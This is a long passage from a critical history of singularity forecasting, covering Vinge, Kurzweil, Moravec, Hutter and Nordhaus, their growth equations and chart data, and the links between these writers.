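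Max More, a philosopher, doubted that machines would go quickly from human ability to something far beyond it. He wrote that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He also expected the rest of the world to slow a superintelligence down, because it would have to raise money, wait for experiments and work with institutions that change slowly. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". In the same exchange, Yudkowsky suggested instead that the final stage might take a fraction of a second.

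The AI researcher Toby Walsh later distinguished doing a task well from getting better at learning. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he pointed out that programs had become much better at recognising speech and images, but that this had not improved their learning methods. People had improved those methods by hand. Walsh argued that humans are similar, because they can learn a new task much more easily than they can learn to learn better.

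This was one of Walsh's strongest arguments, but it described the programs of 2016. Designing learning methods is itself a task, and a program that becomes good at AI research can improve those methods even if its other skills don't help. The argument becomes weaker as AI systems do more of that research.

Walsh also objected that nothing makes human intelligence a special threshold. Vinge's argument does not need it to be one, because human researchers set the present rate of progress, and machines that can do their work would raise it wherever humans fall on a wider scale of intelligence. Walsh's reply to arguments of this kind was that they assume people are clever enough to build such machines.

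Walsh predicted that people would build superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056. He denied only that its intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. People might have to program much of the AI painstakingly themselves, without help from an accelerating process.

### Speed, intelligence and upper limits

Several critics used Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed to argue against runaway machine intelligence. Walsh's first objection was that faster chips alone would not make a machine intelligent, just as thinking faster would not teach a dog chess. Alexander Chislenko, commenting in 1998, wrote that if programmers could only model a small insect, computers a million times more powerful would give them a lot of very fast insects. Vinge had also distinguished speed from intelligence, so the example does not refute him, but it does show that a hardware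 trend can support only his weak form of superhumanity.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined what speed contributes by considering a mind and its surroundings separately. If both speed up by the same amount, the mind notices nothing, and a simulated society could pass through an unlimited future while its members saw only the outside world slowing down. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer before each decision, but it receives less new information per hour of its own time. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind is better informed but has less time to reflect. Speed therefore improves decisions only while there is something useful left to work out from the available information.

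He also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it does, because a perfect strategy exists. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far too much computing. Hutter and a colleague had proposed a general measure of intelligence, the average success of an agent across all possible environments. It runs from zero to one, with a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but better machines could come closer and closer to it.

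Intelligence cannot become infinite on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, though the choice of scale affects how the growth looks. If I is intelligence on this measure, 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I approaches 1. A machine that improves from 0.99 to 0.999 gains less than one per cent on the first scale but becomes ten times as intelligent on the second. Hutter thought the first scale was more plausible for chess. He left the question open for the real world, because a tiny advantage there might decide which agents survive.

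Walsh made a related argument from the theory of computation, that some problems grow harder faster than computers can improve. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can only increase n by about ten in the same time. Because of such limits, even a superhuman machine could not solve everything, but the limits apply equally to people, so they do not show that the machine would be close to the human level.

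### Whether people could foresee anything beyond it

Vinge sometimes stated his conclusion in its strongest form. In a 1995 passage from *Wired* that Elon University reproduces, he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This claim is separate from the idea of runaway progress. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 exchange, pointed out that progress could become extremely fast and machines superintelligent while the results remained partly predictable.

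Bostrom thought that people could predict some of what would happen after superintelligence arrived. People would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence their values. If the superintelligences' technology was powerful enough to reshape the world to suit those values, anyone who knew the values could predict a good deal about the result. He also expected superintelligences to spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light. He admitted that his prediction would fail if the designers made a serious mistake about the values. He also had a practical objection to the word "unknowable", which was that people who believed the outcome was unknowable would have no grounds for trying to make one outcome more likely than another.

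The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to predict what superhuman machines could not do from the physical laws that apply to every machine. No machine is likely to send signals faster than light or to copy an unknown quantum state. Researchers discovered the second limit only in 1982, although it follows from physics known since the 1920s. People may therefore be able to work out further limits before any superhuman machine exists. These limits are not enough to predict what such a machine would choose to do.

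Hanson rejected the comparison behind the claim, that humans are to their successors as goldfish are to humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they have no abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and can grasp almost anything explained in enough detail. Large groups of people also already manage systems that no single member understands. He expected the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities", as it always had. He also noticed that Vinge did not fully believe his own claim, since Vinge liked to imagine the world afterwards. The 1993 essay supports Hanson here, because it discusses how superhuman minds might communicate and merge.

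Hanson's reply is weaker when nobody is willing to explain, as in a case Hutter described. A simulated society would have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it. Outside observers could still measure rough physical properties, such as heat, but might not be able to tell that they were watching intelligence. This supports Vinge's conclusion, but only for outsiders who get no help from inside.

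Solomonoff thought that very intelligent machines could predict the results of social policies better than people ever had, because they would have better models and more computing power. He admitted that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. He also wanted machines to explain each new technology in terms that people could follow, and wrote that people would be foolish to use one they could not understand. Vinge and Solomonoff could both be right about forecasting, since Vinge was writing about people before such machines existed and Solomonoff about people who could use them. But Solomonoff assumed that the machines would go on serving people, while Vinge thought that they would not be anyone's tools.

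### The window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge stood by 2030 as the latest likely date. In a later statement that *A Finite Future* quotes, he said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by then, barring a catastrophe such as a nuclear world war. He died in March 2024. In October 2026, a little over four years of his window remained.

The warning sign Vinge described did not appear, since computing power kept growing after the early 2000s. By Moravec's estimates, hardware that matched the brain arrived between 2004 and 2025, depending on which of his figures one uses and which kind of machine one counts. This supports only the first part of Vinge's argument, because he expected programmers to need hardware more powerful than the brain.

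If AI systems make AI research faster, that supports Vinge's claim that intelligent machines would drive progress, but a single gain fits Hanson's one-time jump equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether each generation of systems shortens the time to the next. They would also have to measure the whole process, including experiments and chip manufacturing, because a laboratory that writes programs twice as fast may still wait just as long for its results.

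The date would remain uncertain even after a clear doubling of research capacity. In Solomonoff's model, a community that has just doubled its research capacity is 5.7 years from the infinity point if R, the rate of spending, is 0.1, and 3.6 years from it if R is 1. If the doubling had come in October 2026, the infinity point would fall in 2032 at the lower rate, outside Vinge's window, and in 2030 at the higher rate, just inside it.

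## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge expected greater-than-human minds to cause the singularity, while Ray Kurzweil derived it from a general law of progress, which he called the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil argued that each stage of evolution or technology supplies better tools for the next, so progress has been accelerating since life began, and thinking machines are one result. He used the law to forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045.

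### *The Age of Intelligent Machines*

Before he became a forecaster, Kurzweil invented the first optical scanner that could interpret any typeface, then built a reading machine for blind people, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* recounts. Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that he had realised in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to model how fast electronic components were improving so that he could design products for the parts that would exist when he finished.

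MIT Press published Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990. It is a history of computing and artificial intelligence, from their roots in philosophy and mathematics to the programs of the 1980s. Other writers, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, contributed chapters. *Programs for the Future*, a review in Reason, describes the book's message as the hope that intelligent machines would expand human freedom.

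Kurzweil has given two accounts of whether the law was already in this book. In 2005 he wrote that he had gathered the data and developed the theory during the 1990s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) called the law the fundamental thesis of all three of his books on the future of technology, including the one from 1990. The 2005 account is more credible because it is more specific and gives him less credit. He also seems to have adopted the word "singularity" later. When he traced its history in 2001, he named von Neumann, Good and Vinge, and claimed no early use for himself.

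The chronology in Kurzweil's 1990 book placed the first computer to pass Turing's test between 2020 and 2070. He later settled on 2029. For chess, he worked out how many moves ahead a computer would have to look to play like the world champion, and when special-purpose machines would be fast enough. In a column from the early 1990s, he said that when the leading chess computer was rated 2400 and the human champion 2800, he had predicted a computer champion by the end of the decade. By 2010 he remembered the deadline as 1998, while Reason's reviewer had understood it as fifteen years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the forecast was right under any of these deadlines.

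He also forecast a worldwide information network that would link almost all organisations and tens of millions of people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*. The growth of the World Wide Web in the 1990s confirmed this. His claim in 2010 to have foreseen the end of the Soviet Union is harder to assess. He had expected decentralised communication to bring it down. It dissolved in 1991, but this does not show that communication was the cause.

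### From the 1999 book to the date of 2045

Kurzweil set out the law at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with a century of figures on the price of computing and forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he took up Vinge's term and defined the singularity as technical change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He disagreed that nobody could see past it, arguing that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life afterwards, and that by then they will have merged with their machines and become far more intelligent themselves.

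Kurzweil's account of the history of the word "singularity" has two weaknesses. He presented the sentence about an "essential singularity" as von Neumann's own words, although it is Ulam's paraphrase. In 2005 he added that von Neumann had observed that progress is exponential, but Ulam described the acceleration without specifying that it was exponential. Kurzweil also started Vinge's part of the story with his 1986 novel, omitting his 1983 *Omni* article.

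In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil gave the singularity a date. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, and people to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. The machines they added in one year would then have a capacity of

(10¹² dollars / 10³ dollars) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of all human brains together at 10²⁶ calculations per second. He dated the singularity to 2045 because he expected the machines built that year to be a billion times as powerful as that. He rejected the early 2030s, when a year's new machines would only equal all human brains, because that would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence.

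The date depends on this choice of threshold. At the rate of improvement Kurzweil expected, a factor of a million instead of a billion would have put the singularity about seven years earlier. He had to choose a threshold because no point on his curve marks the singularity. He acknowledged that growth rates would remain finite and would only appear vertical to people without enhanced minds. He also wrote that progress in 2005 was approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but an exponential curve has no such point.

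### One S-curve after another

Single technologies do not improve exponentially for long. Kurzweil's mechanism explains how progress as a whole could still do so:

1. A new method improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches its limits. Plotted against time, its performance forms an S-curve.
2. As the method levels off, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement. When they could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper in the 1950s, they turned to transistors.
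3. The replacement begins an S-curve of its own and rises beyond the old limit.
4. Engineers design each replacement with the tools that the last one gave them, as when they use computers to design computers, so changes of method come faster and faster.

Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to biology. He wrote that cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

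The mechanism alone does not guarantee exponential growth. Suppose that every method improves performance tenfold before it is exhausted. If each takes twenty years, three methods yield a thousandfold gain in sixty years, and growth is exponential. If they take twenty, thirty and forty years, the same gain takes ninety years, and growth slows even though a new method always replaces the old one. If the first takes twenty years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into forty years. Only data can show which pattern technology follows.

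### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It shows how many calculations per second each could do for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five generations of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, so the growth in computing power per dollar began several decades before the integrated circuit.

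Moravec had already drawn a similar curve, starting from the mechanical calculators of 1900, for *Mind Children*. Kurzweil added the claim that the growth rate was itself increasing. On a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line, his points bent upwards. He found that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

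calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It never becomes infinite. The figures below are the formula's values for particular years.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 |
| 1950 | about 1 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion |
| 2025 | 50 thousand trillion (5 × 10¹⁶) |
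| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ |

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

Prices since 2001 support the exponential but not the double exponential. The 2025 graphics card that comes closest to Moravec's target costs $999 and performs about 56 trillion operations a second, a level the formula gives for 2016. From the formula's value for 2000 to this card, computing power per dollar doubled about every 21 months, whereas Kurzweil's curve requires a doubling every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months by 2025. He did assume that machines would use simpler calculations to imitate neurons, and Nvidia rates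 the card at about 1,800 trillion low-precision operations a second, the kind AI programs use. That is still only about a tenth of his figure for the brain, two years after the date he gave.

Kurzweil's formula also eventually exceeds a physical limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and Kurzweil's curve passes that figure around 2090. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing would not approach its physical limits in this century. By 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century, which agrees better with his formula.

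### Why Kurzweil's equations never reach infinity

Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a small model with two quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = aW

dW/dt = cV

Here a and c are constants. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = acW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To explain why the rate itself had risen, Kurzweil added the money people spend on computers, N, which also grows exponentially. If N = e^(gt) and W starts at 1, then

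dW/dt = acNW

W = exp[(ac/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil claimed, but the algebra in his essay is wrong and ends with an expression whose exponent grows only as the square of time. The more serious problem is that spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy for ever. Once that spending reaches a fixed share of output, the extra acceleration fades.

Moravec had used the same two quantities two years earlier and reached a very different result. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power instead of adding to it:

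V = e^W

He then considered who produces the knowledge. If people do, working at a steady pace, W rises by the same amount each year and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all of it, at a rate proportional to their power, then dW/dt = V. This leads to dV/dt = V², the kind of equation that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the case he considered most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them:

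dW/dt = 1 + V

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

In this solution, the singularity comes at t = 0, and earlier times are negative. People and computers contribute equally when V = 1. V becomes infinite exactly one doubling period later, where the doubling period is the time people would take to double computing power on their own. If that took two years, the singularity would come two years after computers began contributing as much as people.

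Kurzweil and Moravec therefore agreed that computers help to design computers, but differed about how much new knowledge increases computing power. Moravec multiplied the gains from separate innovations because many innovations are independent. A better sorting method might halve the work, a better processor design might double the computation from each circuit, and a better manufacturing process might double the circuits on a chip, for a combined eightfold gain. Kurzweil gave almost the same reason for multiplying, and called his own assumption, that V is proportional to W, conservative. Moravec called his assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and because searching a growing stock of knowledge takes more and more computing.

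He tried weaker assumptions to see when the singularity would vanish. It survived when he replaced W in the exponent by its square root or its fourth root, and disappeared only when V was simply proportional to W. If V grows as the square of W, it returns. Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary with the equation

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start

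x = (n/(n − t))^n

This reaches infinity at t = n for any exponent greater than 1. He found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) produces a double exponential, which grows faster than a plain exponential but, unlike the solutions to these equations, stays finite at every date.

The chart of 49 machines cannot show whether growth would ever become infinite, because past figures can fit either kind of growth. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list exchange from late 1999, contains two objections to the equations. The programmer Hal Finney, who had recently presented similar mathematics, argued that the growth of knowledge would not stay proportional to computing power, because returns would diminish and so many computers and people would be difficult to coordinate. Another participant replied that the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

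### Whether a trend can be a law

Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, had described Moore's law as a set of expectations and goals in the chip industry. On that view, the trend lasts only as long as companies keep investing to meet it. Kurzweil answered that computing had been getting exponentially cheaper since the census machines of 1890, long before anyone set such goals. This rebuts Isaac, but the trend's long history does not show that it must continue.

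The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a device from 1901 that gave better value than one from 2001. That comparison shows only that computers became cheaper, which nobody disputes. The choice of machines matters for Kurzweil's more specific claim that the rate of improvement was rising.

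Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the general objection in *Technology Review* in 2011, writing that such laws work until they don't and that the brain becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. Kurzweil replied that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of unpredictable events. He gave the example of a gas, whose overall behaviour can be predicted from the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison makes his law seem better supported than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of an enormous number of molecules, whereas Kurzweil had only five generations of computing hardware and could not derive from them that a sixth would follow.

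Kurzweil also narrowed the law, which in 2001 he had applied to all of technology. By 2010 he limited it to information technologies, and answered a joke about the number of blades on razors by saying that shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology. The narrower law is more plausible, because storing or processing a bit of information needs very little material. But it is also harder to refute, because a defender can say that any technology that fails to improve exponentially is not yet an information technology.

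At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene in fat cells. No such drug had appeared by 2013. Despite faster gene sequencing, developers still needed years to get a drug from mice to patients. The weight-loss drugs that became common in the 2020s work mainly by reducing appetite.

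### Milestones and the rate of progress

Kurzweil's broadest claim was that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He wrote that the twenty-first century would therefore produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the first 100 years' worth would take only 25 years. These figures somewhat overstate the pace, apparently because he credited each decade with the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises continuously, the century produces roughly 15,000 years of progress, and the first 100 years' worth takes 30 years.

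In 2005 Kurzweil expressed the same idea as twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and another twenty in the next seven. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, treats these figures as the start of a series and objects that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many would fit into 28 years. But under Kurzweil's rule the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the third twenty years of progress takes about four and a half years and the fourth about three and a half, and growth remains finite.

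A more basic problem is that progress has no unit. Kurzweil measured it by the time between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted fifteen lists of such events from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, to avoid relying on his own selection. The gaps between events shrink towards the present on all fifteen lists.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected most of these lists for a 2002 article. He found that an S-curve fitted the data better than an exponential and inferred, contrary to Kurzweil, that the rate of change was near its peak and would decline. He later criticised Kurzweil's use of the lists because they were not precise or independent measurements. The compilers had to judge which events mattered, and Modis had supplied some of the dates himself.

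Using fifteen lists answers the charge that Kurzweil chose the events, but not the objection that all the compilers may have shared a bias. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history. A compiler who picks one event from about 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago will find the gaps shrinking tenfold each time, whatever the true rate of progress. Someone doing the same in 1500 would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1500.

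In an article published about two decades after his first, Modis wrote that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, and that none had occurred. This counts against Kurzweil, but not conclusively, because deciding whether smartphones or recent AI systems belong on the list takes the same kind of judgement that made the original lists unreliable.

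### Signs of acceleration in the economy

Economic output is a better measure, because statisticians record it every year. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson noted that over the last few centuries population had doubled about every 70 years and consumption per person about every 35. At those rates, total consumption doubles about every 23 years. Computing power had doubled every two years for half a century, but the economy had not grown nearly as fast.

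William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, examined the reason in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. The answer depends on whether computing can replace other things. Suppose that information goods make up 5 per cent of the economy and improve by 40 per cent a year, while everything else improves by 1 per cent. Overall growth is then

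0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.95 per cent

If people respond to falling prices by shifting their spending towards information goods until these make up half the economy, growth rises above 20 per cent. If they spend the savings on housing and health care instead, and information goods fall to 1 per cent of the economy, growth drops to 1.4 per cent, because the slowest industries hold back the whole economy however fast computers improve.

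Nordhaus looked for the signs that the first case would produce, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Most were missing from the American data. A few trends pointed in the predicted direction, but at their recent pace they would take about a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity. His tests cover the economy up to the 2010s, so they could not detect the effects of a later machine that could replace human workers. They do show that decades of exponential progress in computing had not produced accelerating growth in output.

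Kurzweil seems never to have answered Nordhaus directly. He had argued in 2005 that official statistics miss much of the benefit of better computers, because they count a $1,000 machine as $1,000 of output however powerful it is. The United States does adjust its figures for computer quality, though imperfectly. Kurzweil also thought productivity growth was entering the steep part of its curve, but American productivity growth slowed from nearly 3 per cent a year in the decade before 2005 to about half that in the decade after.

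### Kurzweil's own score

In 2010 Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected them to come true within a few years. He allowed this margin because his predictions were for whole decades, not single years.

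Several of the other grades depend on generous readings. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted telephones in shirt pockets and music players pinned to blouses as examples. He considered his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboards true because he counted cameras and music players as computers. He defended a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye by saying that he had never said they would be common. But in another article he had written that by 2009 computers would disappear and "displays will be written directly onto our retinas".

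His hardware forecasts did better. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010. IBM's Sequoia reached a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2012, two years late. He was less accurate when a forecast depended on people adopting a technology or programmers making it work. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to assess the 1999 book's predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half plainly false.

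### The dates of 2029 and 2045 since 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He told *The Guardian* that June that AI would match the most skilled people in most respects by 2029, but allowed a few more years for some skills, such as writing prize-winning screenplays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a more demanding version of the forecast, in which an AI can do "everything that any human being can do" by 2029.

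His description of 2045 has varied more. *Machines of Loving Grace*, which disputes that any law makes the singularity inevitable, quotes his prediction that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. In the *Guardian* interview, he predicted a millionfold expansion by 2045. On the curve from his 2001 essay, a thousandfold difference in computing power corresponds to about seven years, but he did not change the date.

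Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has a definite test, unlike his forecast for 2045. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, with the winnings to go to charity, that a computer would pass a version of Turing's test by the end of 2029. The computer must convince human judges that it is human during two-hour interviews.

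## How the writers met and how their ideas spread

Moravec, Drexler, Vinge and Kurzweil all expected machines to overtake human intelligence and then speed up technical progress. They may have taken these ideas from one another or reached them separately from the same sources. Publication dates can rule out some borrowing, because a writer cannot have taken an argument from a book that came out after his own.

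The table covers texts and contacts from 1976 to 1993. In it, "meeting" means any documented personal contact, and "likeness" means that two arguments resemble each other without a documented link.

| Date | Text or event | Connection | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1978 | Moravec's essay on computing power | Machines redesign themselves, as in Good's 1965 paper | Likeness |
| 1981 | Drexler's paper on molecular engineering | Refers to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman | Citation |
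| January 1983 | Vinge's article in *Omni* | People create intelligence greater than their own, as in Good | Likeness |
| 1984 | New edition of Vinge's novella *True Names* | Marvin Minsky writes an afterword | Review |
| 1985 | Solomonoff's equations | Runaway progress, as in Vinge | Likeness |
| 1986 | Drexler's *Engines of Creation* | Minsky, his mentor, writes the foreword | Meeting |
| October 1986 | *Technology Review* | Moravec reviews *Engines of Creation* | Review |
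| December 1987 | MIT Nanotechnology Study Group | Moravec lectures to followers of Drexler's work | Meeting |
| 1988 | Moravec's *Mind Children* | Extremely small computers, as in Drexler | Likeness |
| 1990 | Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | Minsky, his mentor, contributes a chapter | Meeting |
| 1993 | Vinge's symposium paper | Cites Good, Drexler and Moravec | Citation |

Vinge's *Omni* article came out three years before Drexler's book, five before Moravec's and seven before Kurzweil's, so he cannot have taken the idea of a singularity from any of those books. He could have read Moravec's 1978 essay in *Analog*, since the magazine had also published Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!". But Vinge argued from the difficulty of imagining a mind better than his own, not from the price of transistors as Moravec had.

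The writers also disagreed on points where they would probably have agreed if one had borrowed from another. Moravec and Drexler differed over whether human-level machines would need assemblers first, and Drexler and Vinge differed over whether anyone could see past the transition. They also used different names for it. *Editor's Notes* (1987), in the home-computer magazine Compute!, reported in October that Drexler expected "the Breakthrough" within about twenty years, give or take a decade or two. Vinge's term, "singularity", had been in print for more than four years by then.

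### Common sources

The similarities between the writers' ideas are easier to explain by what they had all read or heard. Moore's law was common knowledge among engineers, and Good's paper had been in print for nearly twenty years when Vinge wrote for *Omni*. More than one of the writers also took ideas from the laboratories where artificial intelligence began. McCarthy had been Moravec's adviser at Stanford, and Drexler based one of his calculations on McCarthy's remark about ten thousand minds in a building.

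It is harder to show that a particular source gave a writer his idea. In a lecture in Pasadena in December 1959, Feynman described how far engineers could shrink machines within the laws of physics. The historian Patrick McCray, who wrote the main study of these circles, names the lecture in *California Dreamin'* (2012) as one of Drexler's inspirations, along with advances in microelectronics and protein engineering. But according to Reason's *Premature Prophets*, a review of McCray's book *The Visioneers*, people had largely forgotten the lecture and Drexler revived its ideas independently. Drexler mentioned Feynman in his 1981 paper, so he knew of the lecture by then, but he could still have had the idea first and found the precedent afterwards. The same uncertainty applies to Vinge, who credited Good in 1993, ten years after his own article.

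McCray suggests how people could come to share ideas without meeting. He describes these enthusiasts as "textual communities", groups that built up a shared set of books and articles and discussed them in newsletters and at conferences. The description fits the evidence well, but it would explain almost any resemblance between two writers who read the same magazines, so it becomes useful when a document shows who read what.

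### Moravec's review of *Engines of Creation*

The clearest such document is Moravec's *Book Review* (1986), a two-page review of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the October issue of *Technology Review*, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Moravec found Drexler's central point convincing. He thought construction on the atomic scale was inevitable and agreed that it would take less than fifty years. He wrote that technology would soon reach "a kind of escape velocity" and carry people into a radically different world.

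Moravec went further than the book in expecting the benefits to be "without limit". Drexler had given a chapter to limits and expected progress in hardware to stop at a plateau. Moravec's support mattered because *Engines* had only one other major review, in *The New York Times*, and that reviewer doubted the timetable. He pointed out that the first living cells probably had proteins much like modern ones, yet evolution took about two billion years to get from those cells to a nerve cell.

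The review shows that Moravec had read Drexler by October 1986 and accepted his argument. Moravec had published his own main forecast eight years earlier, so the review is not evidence that he got it from Drexler. Drexler may have influenced what Moravec wrote about hardware. McCarthy's *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, which he filed at the end of December 1986, refers to the manuscript's ideas for "nanocomputers", a word that Drexler had used in *Engines*. Molecular computers would also have given Moravec a reason to expect prices to keep falling after silicon chips reached their limits.

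McCarthy also asked Moravec for full references, "so that readers can follow his tracks". He wanted Moravec to credit, among other sources, *Waldo*, Robert Heinlein's science-fiction story about mechanical hands that copy and amplify a person's hand movements, though McCarthy could not remember who wrote it. Heinlein's hero makes smaller and smaller hands until he can work on microscopic tissue. Feynman proposed a similar series of hands in his lecture. An idea could pass through fiction, a lecture and a technical book while the people using it forgot where it came from.

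Moravec's next recorded contact with Drexler's supporters was a lecture to the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group in December 1987. According to CDA News' *Drexler's Engines of Creation Probes Consequences of Design at the Nano Level*, he discussed the possibility that tiny machines would escape control, multiply and improve themselves at people's expense. He and Vinge both have papers in the proceedings of the 1993 symposium where Vinge presented his full argument. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec compared the machines of the time with simple invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to produce reptile-like robots within a decade. Vinge's paper shows that he knew Moravec's forecasts, but the shared volume does not show that the two men discussed their forecasts with each other.

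### Marvin Minsky

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had the most documented links to the four writers. According to McCray, he was Kurzweil's mentor and later supervised Drexler's doctoral work. He also wrote an afterword to a novella by Vinge, though this is weaker evidence of a link because he could have written it without knowing Vinge.

Drexler also called Minsky his mentor. MIT Technology Review reported that Drexler, in a speech at a nanotechnology conference, recalled Minsky recommending rudeness as a way to advance science, and then attacked his own critics. Minsky also worked with the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and his wife Christine Peterson founded in 1986. McCray places Minsky on its board, while the heading of *Virtual Molecular Reality*, Minsky (1995) calls him an adviser. Drexler introduced that talk and joked that Minsky wanted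 the audience to think of him that day as the inventor of a microscope and not as a founder of artificial intelligence.

Minsky's reputation helped Drexler with readers who could not judge the chemistry. The editor of Compute! cited Minsky as evidence that Drexler was not "a mystic on the fringes of modern science". This was a weak reason to trust Drexler's proposal, since Minsky's expertise was in computing and the main doubts came from chemists.

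Minsky did not share all the ideas of the people he helped. In his foreword to *Engines*, which Drexler reprinted in 2006, he wrote that daily life had not changed very much in the previous fifty years. He thought television had mattered less than radio, and radio less than the telephone. Aeroplanes had cut journeys from days to hours, but he thought railways and cars had made a bigger difference by cutting them from weeks to days. He expected much greater change only after engineers learned to stack atoms, when fifty years might bring more change than all the time since the Middle Ages.

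Minsky was therefore forecasting a sudden break after a fairly quiet period. Drexler similarly expected a leap once assemblers arrived, but Minsky's forecast conflicts with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, under which progress has been speeding up all along. Kurzweil may have learned a great deal from Minsky, but this part of his argument must have come from elsewhere.

Minsky also warned in the foreword that long-range forecasts are like tall, slender towers, which fall if one support fails. He praised Drexler for supporting each important step in several ways and for exposing his ideas to sceptics and dreamers at MIT for years. Minsky's point about having several supports resembles Vinge's later claim that four routes to superhuman intelligence were safer than one.

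### Space colonies and the L5 Society

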